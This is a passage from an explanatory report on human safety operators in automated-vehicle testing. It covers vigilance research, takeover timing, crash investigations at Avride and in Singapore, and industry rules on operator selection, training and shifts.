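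Paid operators in Linköping, Sweden, did better, though not in every respect. In *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025) studied all eight people who supervised the automated shuttles at one site. They were professional bus drivers who averaged 17 years' experience and had four days of training on the shuttles. In one part of the study, they wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift, on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb.

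For six places along the route, the researchers had decided in advance where an operator needed to look. On average, the operators failed to look left in 21% of the cases where it was necessary, right in 38% and to the rear in 58%. They spent 3% of the time looking at a phone, mostly at one bus stop, where the figure was about 10%. This suggests that they saved the phone for a quiet moment, though they also used it for some of their work.

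A settled habit of relying on the shuttle explains these missed glances better than tiredness does, because the operators divided their attention in almost the same way in both hours. Ahlström and colleagues offer this explanation, but add that the operators may have covered the sides and mirrors with peripheral vision, which the glasses could not record. The study also did not observe the same people driving an ordinary bus, so some of the missed glances may have nothing to do with automation.

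Sleepiness was a smaller problem. The operators rated themselves every five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Their ratings rose by about one point over an hour of supervision but were not significantly higher in the last hour of the shift than in the first, perhaps because the operators could take breaks. In a separate two-month log, operators had slept for less than six hours before 27% of the recorded shifts, but they rated themselves 7 (sleepy) or higher only about 1% of the time.

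The employer had handpicked these operators for their health and dedication, and it scheduled their work carefully. Ahlström and colleagues call the results a best-case scenario. Good selection and scheduling seem to have kept the operators awake, but the operators still did not look everywhere they needed to. The shuttles also travelled at about 13 km/h, which gave an operator more time to recover from a missed glance than one in a car at city speeds would have.

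In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) had seven people act as safety drivers on streets in Sydney. They compared the direction of each person's head with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and classed attention as low in 10 of 25 cases. However, their software sorted the cases into two groups by similarity, so it would have labelled one group "low" even if everyone had been attentive. The researchers also report that attention fell as people became used to the vehicle, which is consistent with complacency, but seven people are too few to establish how large the effect is.

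### Experiments with ordinary drivers

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) tested how people respond when a system fails after working reliably over repeated drives. Participants' trust rose slightly over the early sessions and then levelled off. At the end of the last drive, the system failed to deal with an obstacle. Two participants (9%, which implies a sample of 22) hit it, and another eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Because participants met the failure only at the end of the series, these figures do not isolate the effect of repetition, but they do show that reliable operation had prepared participants poorly for a failure.

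Automation also changes where people look. For *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 licensed drivers in a simulator. In automated mode, the drivers looked at the in-car display for prolonged periods, although they had no unrelated task. Cai and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze to the road during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving. Those drivers had other tasks to do, so the gap would probably be smaller for test operators, who must watch the road throughout.

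Automating the driving does not necessarily relieve fatigue either. *Mind the road*, a simulator study of brain activity during automated and manual driving, says it is unclear whether automated systems can solve driver fatigue. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), a test-track experiment, reports stronger fatigue and underload at level 3, where drivers need not supervise until the car prompts them to take over. A level 3 driver has less to do than a test operator, so that result may overstate the problem for operators.

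### How far the results apply to test operators

Paid operators differ from the ordinary drivers in experiments in ways that should make the operators more attentive. A company selects its operators, trains them on one system, gives them breaks and can dismiss them. Operators also know the vehicle is a prototype, whereas a driver in a study may assume the researchers have made it safe.

Operators, however, have far longer to become complacent than the volunteers in any of the experiments. A volunteer supervises the system for an hour or a few sessions, but an operator may do it every working day, often on the same streets. Favaro and colleagues point out that professional training doesn't eliminate lapses in attention, because researchers have observed brief involuntary sleep in airline pilots during passive monitoring.

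It is reasonable to expect that test operators will also check less after the automation has worked reliably for a long time, and the Swedish study suggests that trained professionals do omit necessary checks. However, the share of test operators who would hit an obstacle may differ from the 9% of volunteers who did, so a company that wants to know its own operators' miss rate has to measure it on its own vehicles.

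### Why better software can make supervision worse

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is closely associated with the argument that an improving ADS can undermine its own supervision. Koopman and Osyk start from the fact that the rate of unhandled errors is the product of two numbers:

$$R = e \times m(e)$$

Here e is the rate at which the ADS makes dangerous errors, and m is the share of those errors that the operator misses. The value of m increases as e falls, because people pay less attention when errors are rare.

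An operator stays alert when the system makes mistakes every few minutes, and a system that almost never makes mistakes may be acceptably safe even with an inattentive operator. Koopman and Osyk place the greatest danger between these two stages, in what they call the "valley of degraded supervision", where the system makes mistakes too often to go unsupervised but too rarely to hold the operator's attention.

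The table below uses assumed numbers to compare two companies whose software improves at the same pace. As errors become rarer, operators at one company become inattentive more quickly than those at the other. All rates are per million miles.

| Dangerous errors | Share missed, weak supervision | Unhandled errors, weak supervision | Share missed, strong supervision | Unhandled errors, strong supervision |
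|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 3% | 6 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 8% | 4 |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 20% | 2 |
| 1 | 95% | about 1 | 40% | 0.4 |

With weak supervision, cutting software errors by 95%, from 1,000 to 50, multiplies the risk to the public by two and a half. Further improvements must then reduce the risk, because operators already miss half of the errors and their miss rate can at most double. With strong supervision, every improvement in the software makes testing safer, even though the operators' miss rate also rises.

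A company might not notice that it has entered the valley. The first company's operators would make 990 justified takeovers per million miles at the start, then 180, then 25. Managers who track takeovers would see steady progress while the number of unhandled errors rose from 10 to 25. A falling count can mean that the software is making fewer errors, that the operators are catching a smaller share of them, or both. To find out which, the company would have to search its recordings for errors that nobody corrected, including the many that caused no harm.

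The argument is weakest on how fast the miss rate rises as errors become rarer. Koopman and Osyk drew their curve from hypothetical data, and neither Waymo's trial nor the Swedish study varied the error rate to measure the effect on misses. The laboratory finding that rare events worsen vigilance supports the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that the miss rate ever rises fast enough to cancel an improvement in the software. The kind of error also matters, since an operator may catch a slow drift out of lane more reliably than a sudden swerve.

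Even so, the argument gives companies a reason to be wary of relaxing supervision to save money as a prototype matures. Koopman and Osyk recommend tightening supervision while a system moves from immature to moderately mature. Waymo's framework raises a similar concern about industry guidance that operators of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than those of early ones. Operators of a late-stage prototype may need less skill at correcting frequent mistakes, but they have less to do and so find it harder to stay attentive. Uber cut its crews from two operators to one when testing seemed to be going well, which by this argument was the wrong time to do so.

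### Giving the operator something to do

If attention declines because events that need a response are rare, a company can add harmless tasks that need one. Under Waymo's framework, operators comment aloud on the driving, label what they see and rate how well the vehicle handles a situation. To rate a manoeuvre, an operator must compare what the vehicle did with what it should have done, which is also necessary for noticing an error. Speaking also lets operators keep their eyes on the road, unlike using a tablet, as Uber's operators did.

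When an operator has not interacted with the vehicle for some time, the software can issue a spoken prompt, such as a question about driving conditions that the operator answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The timing can vary so that experienced operators don't learn to predict it. If the operator misses a prompt, the software can issue another, and after a second miss it can bring in support staff or start a live video feed. Operators are allowed to ignore any prompt, because one at a busy junction could distract them.

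Favaro and colleagues cite research in which such tasks improved drivers' performance and mental state, but they acknowledge that the benefit is short-lived, so the prompts have to recur. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, an EEG study from 2024, explores a related remedy for drivers of partly automated cars. An operator could answer every prompt correctly and still miss a pedestrian whom the car has failed to detect, so a better test would compare how many errors operators miss with and without the prompts.

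The case for training is plausible but rests on less evidence. Ahlström and colleagues suggest that continued training may help operators keep looking in the right places as their confidence in the vehicle grows. Initial training was not enough in Linköping, where operators skipped more than half of the necessary glances to the rear over a year after the shuttles began running.

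## Taking over in time: late, missing and mistaken interventions

An operator who is watching the road can still take over too late, because reacting and braking both use up distance. Suppose a car is travelling at 17.4 m/s (39 mph) towards an obstacle that its ADS has failed to detect. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car stops within

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 17.4 \times 1.5 + \frac{17.4^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 26 + 22 = 48\ \text{m}$$

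At constant speed the car would cover 48 metres in about 2.7 seconds, so an operator who starts reacting later than that cannot stop in time. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the brakes reach full force as soon as the 1.5 seconds are up.

### How much the reaction time matters

Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the warning time that the operator needs:

$$T = t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

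Driving more slowly reduces only the second term. At 10 mph, an operator who takes 1.5 seconds to react still needs 1.8 seconds of warning.

The table applies the formula to several reaction times. Its last column shows what happens at 39 mph if every operator gets the same warning, just long enough for one who reacts in 1.5 seconds.

| Reaction time | Distance to stop from 39 mph | Warning needed at 39 mph | Warning needed at 25 mph | Impact speed from 39 mph with 2.7 s of warning |
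|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 39 m | 2.2 s | 1.8 s | Stops with 9 m to spare |
| 1.5 s | 48 m | 2.7 s | 2.3 s | Just stops |
| 2.0 s | 56 m | 3.2 s | 2.8 s | About 25 mph |
| 2.72 s | 69 m | 4.0 s | 3.5 s | About 39 mph |

If the operator brakes half a second later, the car hits at 25 mph instead of stopping in time, because it keeps moving at full speed during the delay. If the operator takes 2.72 seconds to respond, the car hits when braking has barely begun.

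*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites 2.72 seconds as the average time drivers take to react to a takeover request, an alert to resume control. It also tested lane-keeping in two cars. When these cars reached the limits of their systems, they issued requests only about half a second before leaving the lane, so a driver who waited for the alert would have had almost no chance of correcting the steering.

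Published takeover figures need careful comparison because researchers start and stop timing at different points. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. The lane-keeping researchers call that interval the reaction time, and use "takeover time" for the time left between the driver's action and the collision.

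A test operator with eyes on the road and a foot over the brake should take over faster than the average driver in these studies. But the studies measure takeover time from an alert, which a prototype often doesn't give.

### Failures without an alert

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term "silent failure" for a fault that the vehicle does not announce, for instance because it has misclassified an object. The operator has to work out from the car's behaviour that something is wrong, which takes time not included in the 1.5 seconds.

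The time available to the operator depends on how the ADS normally brakes. If it usually slows for obstacles at a comfortable 3 m/s², then from 39 mph it would start braking about 50 metres away. The operator must start reacting at 48 metres, which leaves less than 0.2 seconds to notice that the car has not slowed as usual and conclude that it will not. If the ADS normally brakes at 2 m/s², it starts at 76 metres and the operator has 1.6 seconds. A prototype that brakes late and hard is therefore harder to supervise than one that brakes early and gently, even if both detect obstacles equally well.

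Experiments confirm that silent failures slow drivers' reactions. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises earlier work in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. In another experiment it cites, drivers busy with other tasks responded more slowly when lane-keeping failed silently, and strayed out of the lane more.

Drivers can also fail to intervene in time while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable system on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the system did not respond. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Those who crashed generally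 reacted later at every stage, and all reported high trust in the automation. The researchers concluded that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act.

These were ordinary drivers, not test operators, and some may have thought a bag wasn't worth swerving for. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often test operators would crash, but the experiment supports the concern that a gaze camera can miss a lapse. A follow-up, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), drew on data from 54 of the drivers to develop an algorithm that uses behaviour earlier in the drive to predict who will crash.

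Displaying the vehicle's planned actions might help operators more than reminders do. According to *From Awareness to Intent*, projecting the planned path onto the windscreen has improved takeovers after silent failures. If the path runs through a pedestrian, the operator can see the error before the car should have braked. The evidence comes from fairly simple scenarios, though, and an operator on a busy street has many paths and people to compare.

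### Avride's crashes in Texas

The robotaxi developer Avride has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since 3 December 2025, with an operator in the driver's seat. On 6 May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Avride's automated driving system (ADS). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the case, reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of them with an alleged minor injury, and estimates the fleet at 200 vehicles.

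NHTSA's staff watched video of all 16 crashes. In each, the ADS was driving and an operator was supervising. The staff saw vehicles change lanes into the path of others or directly into them, fail to slow down for slow-moving, stopped or merging traffic, and strike stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency wrote that the system's performance might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

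*Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds* reports Avride's response that the operators were trained, that most of the vehicles were moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events. Low speed makes it less plausible that the operators had too little time to intervene, but does not rule it out, because at 10 mph reacting takes up most of the 1.8 seconds of warning. *Uber partner Avride is under investigation for self-driving crashes* (2026) reports that Avride declined to explain why the operators had not intervened.

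The company gave a partial explanation in August, when it filed a recall of 223 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride stated that its ADS could veer, merge or otherwise move sideways without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or keeping a safe distance from it. Avride said the software could make such a manoeuvre "with high confidence" when it was wrong, and that these movements could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively", whether or not the indicator was on.

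A rough calculation makes this plausible. Two cars 1.9 metres wide, centred in adjacent 3.5-metre lanes, are 1.6 metres apart. If one drifts towards the other at an average of 1 m/s, they touch after 1.6 seconds. An operator who takes 1.5 seconds to react to the first movement has a tenth of a second left to steer back. The operator is also unlikely to react to the first movement, because a dangerous lane change starts the same way as a safe one.

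The explanation fits the other crashes less well. The recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, but NHTSA also described vehicles that failed to stop for stationary traffic and objects ahead. An operator can usually see a stopped car or a dumpster for longer than 1.6 seconds. The operators in those crashes may have been inattentive, or they may have been watching and expected the ADS to stop, as the drivers on the test track did. Avride also had a reason to attribute the crashes to software it had already corrected, since the alternative was to question its selection and supervision of operators.

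The two federal documents give different numbers of events, and neither explains the difference. NHTSA's opening document gives 16 crashes and lists 18 report numbers, three of which appear to be versions of a single report. According to Avride's chronology in the recall, the agency cited 21 incidents, reported between December 2025 and April 2026, and asked about all 21 in an information request on 26 June.

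### Constraints first, then a warning

Avride limited what the software could do before it gave operators a better alert. Between 5 January and 26 March 2026, it released three updates that constrained sideways manoeuvres, restricted which lanes the ADS could move into and blocked lane changes when the software detected a possible conflict. Every affected vehicle had them by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. The company says these updates resolved the problem. The incident totals alone cannot confirm this, because the incidents span the same months as the updates. Confirming it would require matching each crash to the software version in the vehicle.

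A fourth update, dated 14 July, warns the operator of a possible collision during a sideways manoeuvre. Avride had installed it on 60% of the fleet by 8 August and aimed to finish by the end of the month. The company describes it as additional protection in case the behaviour recurs. The warning relies on the operator to avoid the collision, so it helps only if it comes early enough for them to react. It must also detect conflicts that the lane-change check missed, since the software would otherwise have blocked the manoeuvre.

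NHTSA does not appear to have finished its investigation. The Machine Record's early December 2026 case record, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, lists the opening and the recall but no closure or upgrade to an engineering analysis, NHTSA's more detailed stage of investigation. It also reports Avride's claim that its incidents per mile have steadily fallen.

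### The claim of one attempt in sixteen

The Next Web's *Uber's robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months* states that the operator attempted to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes. Jones writes more cautiously in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that only one instance "noted" an attempt, and adds that some of the crashes involved other drivers turning into the robotaxis.

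NHTSA's opening document neither supports nor contradicts the figure, because it identifies the crash reports by number without the companies' narratives and does not count attempted interventions. The Next Web is also unreliable on the agency's wording, since it quotes NHTSA as writing "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability", which is not the phrase in the document.

Jones's version is safer because a crash narrative is a short account by the company, and it might omit that an operator had begun to press the brake when the vehicles touched. If another driver turned into the robotaxi without warning, the lack of an attempt to intervene also reveals little about the operator. The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm Is Being Investigated for Crashes* suggested that the operators had either caught the mistakes too late or not been paying attention, but labelled this as speculation,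 and the public evidence does not show which happened.

### The Punggol collision, where the operator intervened

Avride's operators apparently did too little. In Singapore, an operator who acted promptly caused a collision that the vehicle would probably have avoided.

On 17 January 2026, a shuttle that the transport company ComfortDelGro runs with the developer Pony.ai was on a familiarisation drive in Punggol, a residential district. It carried an operator but no passengers. At about 3:10 p.m. it detected an object and moved into the adjacent lane. The operator took over but could not complete the manoeuvre in time, and the shuttle hit a road divider. Nobody was hurt.

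Mothership's *Self-driving shuttle hits road divider in Punggol while doing road tests* (2026) reported ComfortDelGro's initial account that there was a small object on the road. A later review by ComfortDelGro and Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) found that the object was not on the road. LTA (2026) reported that the vehicle had still been right to change lanes as a precaution, and that the operator had intervened after seeing it do so "without an obvious reason". A simulation indicated that the vehicle "would likely have completed the manoeuvre safely" without the intervention. The Straits Times' *Punggol self-driving vehicle's collision due to human intervention* omitted "likely". The word matters because a simulation can reproduce the software's decisions more reliably than it can reproduce everything else on the street, and because ComfortDelGro was reviewing its own trial.

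The operator's decision was reasonable given the information available. An Avride operator in Dallas needed to stop the same kind of unexplained move into the next lane. From the driver's seat, the two situations can look the same for the first second, which is when the operator has to decide whether to take over.

This complicates the advice to take over whenever in doubt. Let p be the probability that a puzzling manoeuvre will end in a crash unless the operator intervenes, s the probability that a takeover prevents that crash, and c the probability that a needless takeover causes one. If all crashes are equally serious, a takeover reduces the expected number of crashes when

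$$p \times s > (1 - p) \times c$$

Suppose takeovers prevent 70% of impending crashes, and one needless takeover in 100 causes a crash. The operator should then intervene whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about 1.4%, so even slight doubt justifies a takeover. If a needless takeover halfway through a lane change causes a crash one time in ten, the threshold rises to 12.5%. The Punggol case therefore supports making takeovers safer and helping operators judge the chance of a crash. It only weakly supports telling them to wait, particularly where waiting could mean hitting a pedestrian and intervening might mean scraping a divider.

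LTA and ComfortDelGro reviewed their procedures for switching between automated and manual driving and for deciding when to intervene, and the company resumed its drives on 30 January. Jeffrey Siow, Singapore's acting transport minister, stressed that operators need time to get used to how the vehicles behave. In *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol*, Siow (2026) told parliament that the familiarisation phase is meant to give them that time and to adapt the vehicles to local conditions. ComfortDelGro had begun road testing only on 15 December, so the operator had at most about a month's experience with these vehicles on Singapore's roads. Three transport unions and associations called for adequate training and enough time for operators to learn the systems.

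Experience would help an operator recognise a precautionary lane change more than a rule would. Siow explained in *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses* that companies in Singapore must specify in advance the conditions that require a manual takeover. But an operator who cannot see why the vehicle is changing lanes cannot tell whether such a condition applies. A display showing the detected object and the planned path would have made the reason clear.

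### The November near miss, where both responded

On 5 November 2026, a vehicle run by the ride-hailing company Grab with the developer WeRide was testing a new route in Punggol. It turned left on a green light across a pedestrian crossing that also had a green light. A woman and a girl had been standing at the kerb, and the girl stepped into the road. The vehicle had been tracking both of them, and it braked and steered slightly right. The operator also braked and steered further right, and nobody was hurt.

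LTA's accounts differ on the order of these actions. Chen (2026), in *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl*, reported LTA's statement that the vehicle began to brake and steer, and that the operator "then" took over. In LTA's December account, in The Straits Times' *What happened in the 7 incidents involving self-driving vehicles since July 2026* (2026), the operator acted "at the same time". If the operator acted second, the ADS was already responding to the hazard and the operator added to its response. Simultaneous action would be better evidence that human supervision was working, because it would mean the operator had recognised the danger independently.

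Neither account includes a simulation of the turn without the operator, so it is unknown how much the takeover helped. The pedestrians also helped avoid a collision. In a video of the incident, the girl stops as the vehicle passes in front of her and the woman pulls her back. The vehicle's tracking was of limited use, because the vehicle detected the two people beside the crossing but still turned across their path when they had a green light. LTA told Grab to pause testing at such junctions, and the case was still under review in December.

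### Why crash reports cannot give a success rate

An operator's success rate is the share of impending crashes that the operator prevents by taking over. Crash reports record the failures but almost none of the successes, because a successful takeover leaves no crash to report.

Two hypothetical companies each report 16 crashes. At one, the ADS made 100 errors that would have led to a crash, and operators corrected 84 of them. At the other, it made 1,600 such errors, and operators corrected 1,584. The operators' success rates are 84% and 99%, but both companies' crash reports could show an attempted intervention in only one of the 16 crashes. Even if the press figure for Avride is right, it does not mean that its operators intervene in only one of every 16 dangerous situations.

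Federal data on more crashes has the same gap. In the NHTSA presentation *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, Espeland (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an ADS had been on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. The table covers the 1,437 that involved light vehicles. Its last column, calculated from Espeland's rounded percentages, excludes driverless vehicles.

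| Year | Crashes | Operator had intentionally switched off the ADS, share of all crashes | Same, share of crashes with an operator on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from July) | 65 | 28% | about 29% |
| 2022 | 148 | 13% | about 15% |
| 2023 | 295 | 6% | about 21% |
| 2024 | 495 | 4% | about 25% |
| 2025 (to June) | 434 | 3% | about 30% |

While the share fell from 28% to 3%, driverless vehicles went from 5% of the crashes to 89%. Among crashes with an operator on board, the share did not decline steadily, so the overall fall does not show that operators became better at taking over or that they almost stopped trying. Espeland presents the figures as descriptive statistics and makes no claims about safety.

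A crash that follows a takeover is not always the operator's failure. In one case Espeland quotes, a driver was reversing towards the test vehicle in a parking lot. The operator took over and backed away, but the other driver kept coming and hit the test vehicle.

Sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction are more suggestive. The test vehicle struck the other vehicle in 1 of 30 such crashes when the ADS was still on and an operator was supervising, and in 8 of 24 when the operator had switched the ADS off. Operators may have made some of these situations worse, as in Punggol. They may also have taken over mainly when the test vehicle was already moving into another vehicle, in which case the takeovers were late rather than mistaken. The totals are not enough to separate these explanations, and they exclude every sideswipe that an operator prevented.

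Reports that include near misses capture more takeovers, but not all of them. CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (2026) covers Singapore's first quarterly publication on its trials, which includes events without a collision. LTA described a takeover in only one of the seven incidents, the near miss of 5 November. Operators made others. *Inside Punggol's Autonomous Shuttle Trial*, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), describes a ride by SUTD staff during which another shuttle blocked theirs until the other shuttle's operator steered it clear by hand. The blockage was probably not dangerous.

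Assigning blame can distort the record further. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* (2026) states in its headline that the vehicles caused no accidents from January to September. The January collision falls within that period, so the headline is true only if the operator, not the vehicle, caused it. An assessment of the vehicle and operator together should include the collision.

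### Data on takeovers that prevented crashes

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* cites a December 2015 Google report that recorded 272 occasions on which a test vehicle handed control to its driver after detecting a failure. The count excludes failures the system did not detect, and it does not show how many of the 272 would have ended in a crash if the driver had not taken over.

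Engineers can estimate that by using the recording of each takeover to simulate what the vehicle would have done without it, as LTA and ComfortDelGro did for the January collision. Waymo did this on a larger scale in its 2020 paper on public-road safety, which covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with an operator on board. The company reported 18 actual contacts with vehicles or other objects, and another 29 that its simulations predicted would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

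These 29 cases are direct evidence that operators prevent collisions. They do not give a success rate of 29 out of 47, because the actual contacts include some where another driver hit the Waymo vehicle and its operator could have done nothing. The predictions also depend on Waymo's assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. A takeover that prevented a collision in the simulation might have been unnecessary if the other driver would have braked in reality.

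Avride has some of the material for a similar analysis. During its review for NHTSA, it examined its crashes alongside records of disengagements and near misses, but the recall report includes no figures from those records. If the company simulated those events and published the results, outsiders could compare the sideways manoeuvres that its operators corrected with those that ended in a collision.

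## Rules, training and discipline for test operators

Whether an operator takes over in time depends partly on managers' earlier decisions, such as whom to hire, how long to make shifts and whether to check cabin footage. The most detailed public guidance on these decisions is AVSC's 2019 practice for test operators. Automotive Fleet's *Manufacturers, Ride-Hailers Develop AV Testing Guidelines* (2019) lists Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber among the consortium's members, so the guidance comes from companies that do the testing, and they follow it voluntarily. SAE International (2020) later incorporated the practice into J3018, its guidance on road testing, and upgraded that document from an information report to a recommended practice.

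The table lists the main administrative controls. AVSC recommends most of them, but it specifies only retraining for breaches and leaves other penalties to each company.

| Control | What it targets | How a company finds a problem | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Dangerous driving habits, blind faith in the technology | Record checks, drug tests, interviews | Rejection |
| Training | Ignorance of how the ADS fails, poor takeovers | Written and closed-course tests | No public-road work until the trainee passes |
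| Phone ban | Distraction that the operator chooses | A colleague's report, cabin footage | Retraining or dismissal |
| Shift and break limits | Fatigue | Schedules and time records | Managers change the schedule |
| Crew of two | Lapses that a lone operator would not notice | The colleague sees them happen | A spoken warning, perhaps a report |
| Reminders | Forgetting a rule or drifting away from it | Reminders alone reveal nothing | Nothing, unless someone also checks |
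| Video spot checks | Breaches that nobody reports | A reviewer samples footage | Coaching or a penalty |
| Retraining | Lost skills, repeated mistakes | An infraction, a poor review, a long absence | The operator repeats some or all of the course |
| Suspension | Risk from an operator under suspicion | A report, footage or a crash | The operator stays off the road until managers decide |
| Dismissal | Serious or repeated misconduct | The same | The operator leaves and colleagues hear about it |

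### Selection and training

AVSC recommends hiring only people who have held a licence for at least three years and have no serious traffic violation in the last three. Candidates also take a driving test and a drug test, and the company checks their criminal record. In interviews, it looks for people who like new technology but are not naively confident that it works.

These checks screen out people with a history of dangerous driving. They are less useful for predicting who will still watch the road after an uneventful month. Even the handpicked shuttle operators in Linköping missed many of the necessary glances.

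Training moves from the classroom to a closed course and then to supervised driving on public roads. On the closed course, actors perform scripted movements so that trainees learn how the ADS normally behaves. Instructors then create situations that the ADS cannot handle, and trainees have to intervene. AVSC calls this fault-injection training and advises companies never to do it on public roads.

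Fault injection teaches the right skill, but trainees know a fault is coming, which makes the exercise easier than responding to one on the two-hundredth lap of a public route. A company could make the training more realistic by occasionally introducing a fault without warning during a long, dull session on the closed course. AVSC's approach partly addresses the problem through frequent random exercises that make operators more aware of their own attention, and refresher courses in skills they seldom use on the road.

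Some operators also have to learn to drive from the other side of the car. CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) lists learning left-hand drive among the tasks of operators in Singapore, where cars have the steering wheel on the right.

Outside bodies have begun to check operators' skills and companies' procedures. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) sets up an examination for individual operators, which employers can use when hiring. In December 2021 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium announced that the certification body TÜV SÜD had audited how the developer Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its operators. A certificate can show that an operator knows how to take over, and an audit can show that a company has sensible procedures, but neither measures how often operators look away on an ordinary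 shift.

Training can do harm if it teaches operators to wait too long before intervening. Javier Medrano managed Tesla's tests of Full Self-Driving in Houston until the company fired him in 2025. In a lawsuit, he alleges that Tesla trained its operators to hold back until the last possible moment so that it could gather data, according to SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*. At 39 mph, a car travels nearly nine metres in each half-second of deliberate waiting. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment, according to Independent en Español's *Probadores de autos autónomos de Tesla habrían estado tan saturados*, and the claim remains an allegation.

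### Shifts and breaks

AVSC's baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. Companies are supposed to adjust it for the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and how much rest the operator has had. AVSC also wants a written limit on hours worked in any 24-hour period, but acknowledges that there is no definitive research on how long a test operator can safely work. It refers companies to US limits in other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots and eleven hours of driving for truckers.

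A limit on driving hours designed for truckers may be too long for test operators. Truckers steer throughout, while operators mostly watch, and several studies of supervision found that attention drops within minutes. Supervision also gets harder as failures become rarer, so a limit that suited an early prototype may be too long for a later version.

Limits on hours are unusual among these controls because they mainly constrain managers, who write the schedule. Breaches are easy to find if someone outside the scheduling team checks the time records. Breaks left to operators' discretion are weaker protection. In Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, one operator described working alone for 10 or 11 hours, sometimes until well after midnight. The operator could take a break at any time but still found it hard to stay focused with nobody to talk to.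 Operators may also fail to notice that they need a break.

### A second person in the car

AVSC recommends crews of two in early testing, with a clear division of labour. The second person may take notes and communicate with the control centre, but both crew members must feel free to raise any concern. AVSC bans personal devices for both while the ADS is driving.

The second person can speak up during a lapse, which a supervisor at the depot cannot do. Suppose an operator working nights dozes off in one hour out of every 1,000. If two operators dozed independently, both would doze in the same hour only once in a million hours. The real rate is higher because they work the same shift on the same dark roads. But even if one operator's dozing raised the other's chance of dozing in that hour to one in 20, both would doze in the same hour only once in 20,000 hours. A second person who spends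 the shift looking at a laptop adds less protection, because someone who is awake can still miss a pedestrian.

The colleague also makes a phone ban easier to enforce, if they are willing to report a breach. Two people who always work together may agree not to report each other, and a company can make this less likely by changing the pairs often.

AVSC also advises crews to limit conversation to the safe operation of the vehicle. Conversation can distract an operator at a busy junction, but it is also one of the few things that keep a tired operator awake on an empty road. Waymo has its operators comment aloud on the driving, which avoids the problem because the talk is about the road.

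The main argument against a second person is that it roughly doubles the wage bill for each car. Quartz cites a 2018 survey by the motoring site Jalopnik, which found that Toyota, Nissan and Argo AI all used two people. Uber and Waymo had cut their crews to one as their systems improved.

### The Waymo operator who fell asleep

In June 2018, three months after the death in Tempe, a Waymo minivan hit the median of a freeway near the company's offices in Mountain View, California. Quartz, relying on the news site The Information, reports that the lone operator appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. His foot touched the accelerator, which switched off the ADS. He didn't respond to the bell that signaled manual mode or to the alert that followed. The impact roused him. Nobody was hurt, and he drove back to the office.

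Most of the rules in the table would have made no difference. The operator wasn't using a phone, and a break every two hours would have come an hour too late. He presumably knew about the Tempe crash, as everyone in his job did, so he must have been about as afraid of the consequences as an operator could be.

Quartz reports that the operator who fell asleep "no longer works for Waymo", without saying whether the company dismissed him. Waymo also put a second operator on night shifts, which helps protect against any operator falling asleep, whereas a dismissal removes only one who already has. At a meeting about the crash, someone asked whether operators were on the road too long and was told they could take a break whenever they needed one.

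Later that year Waymo tightened supervision of its most advanced prototypes too. For about a year, their operators had generally sat in the passenger seat or the back. The Information's *Waymo’s Cars Play It Safer After Incidents and ‘Driver Fatigue’* reports that the company returned them to the driver's seat because of safety concerns.

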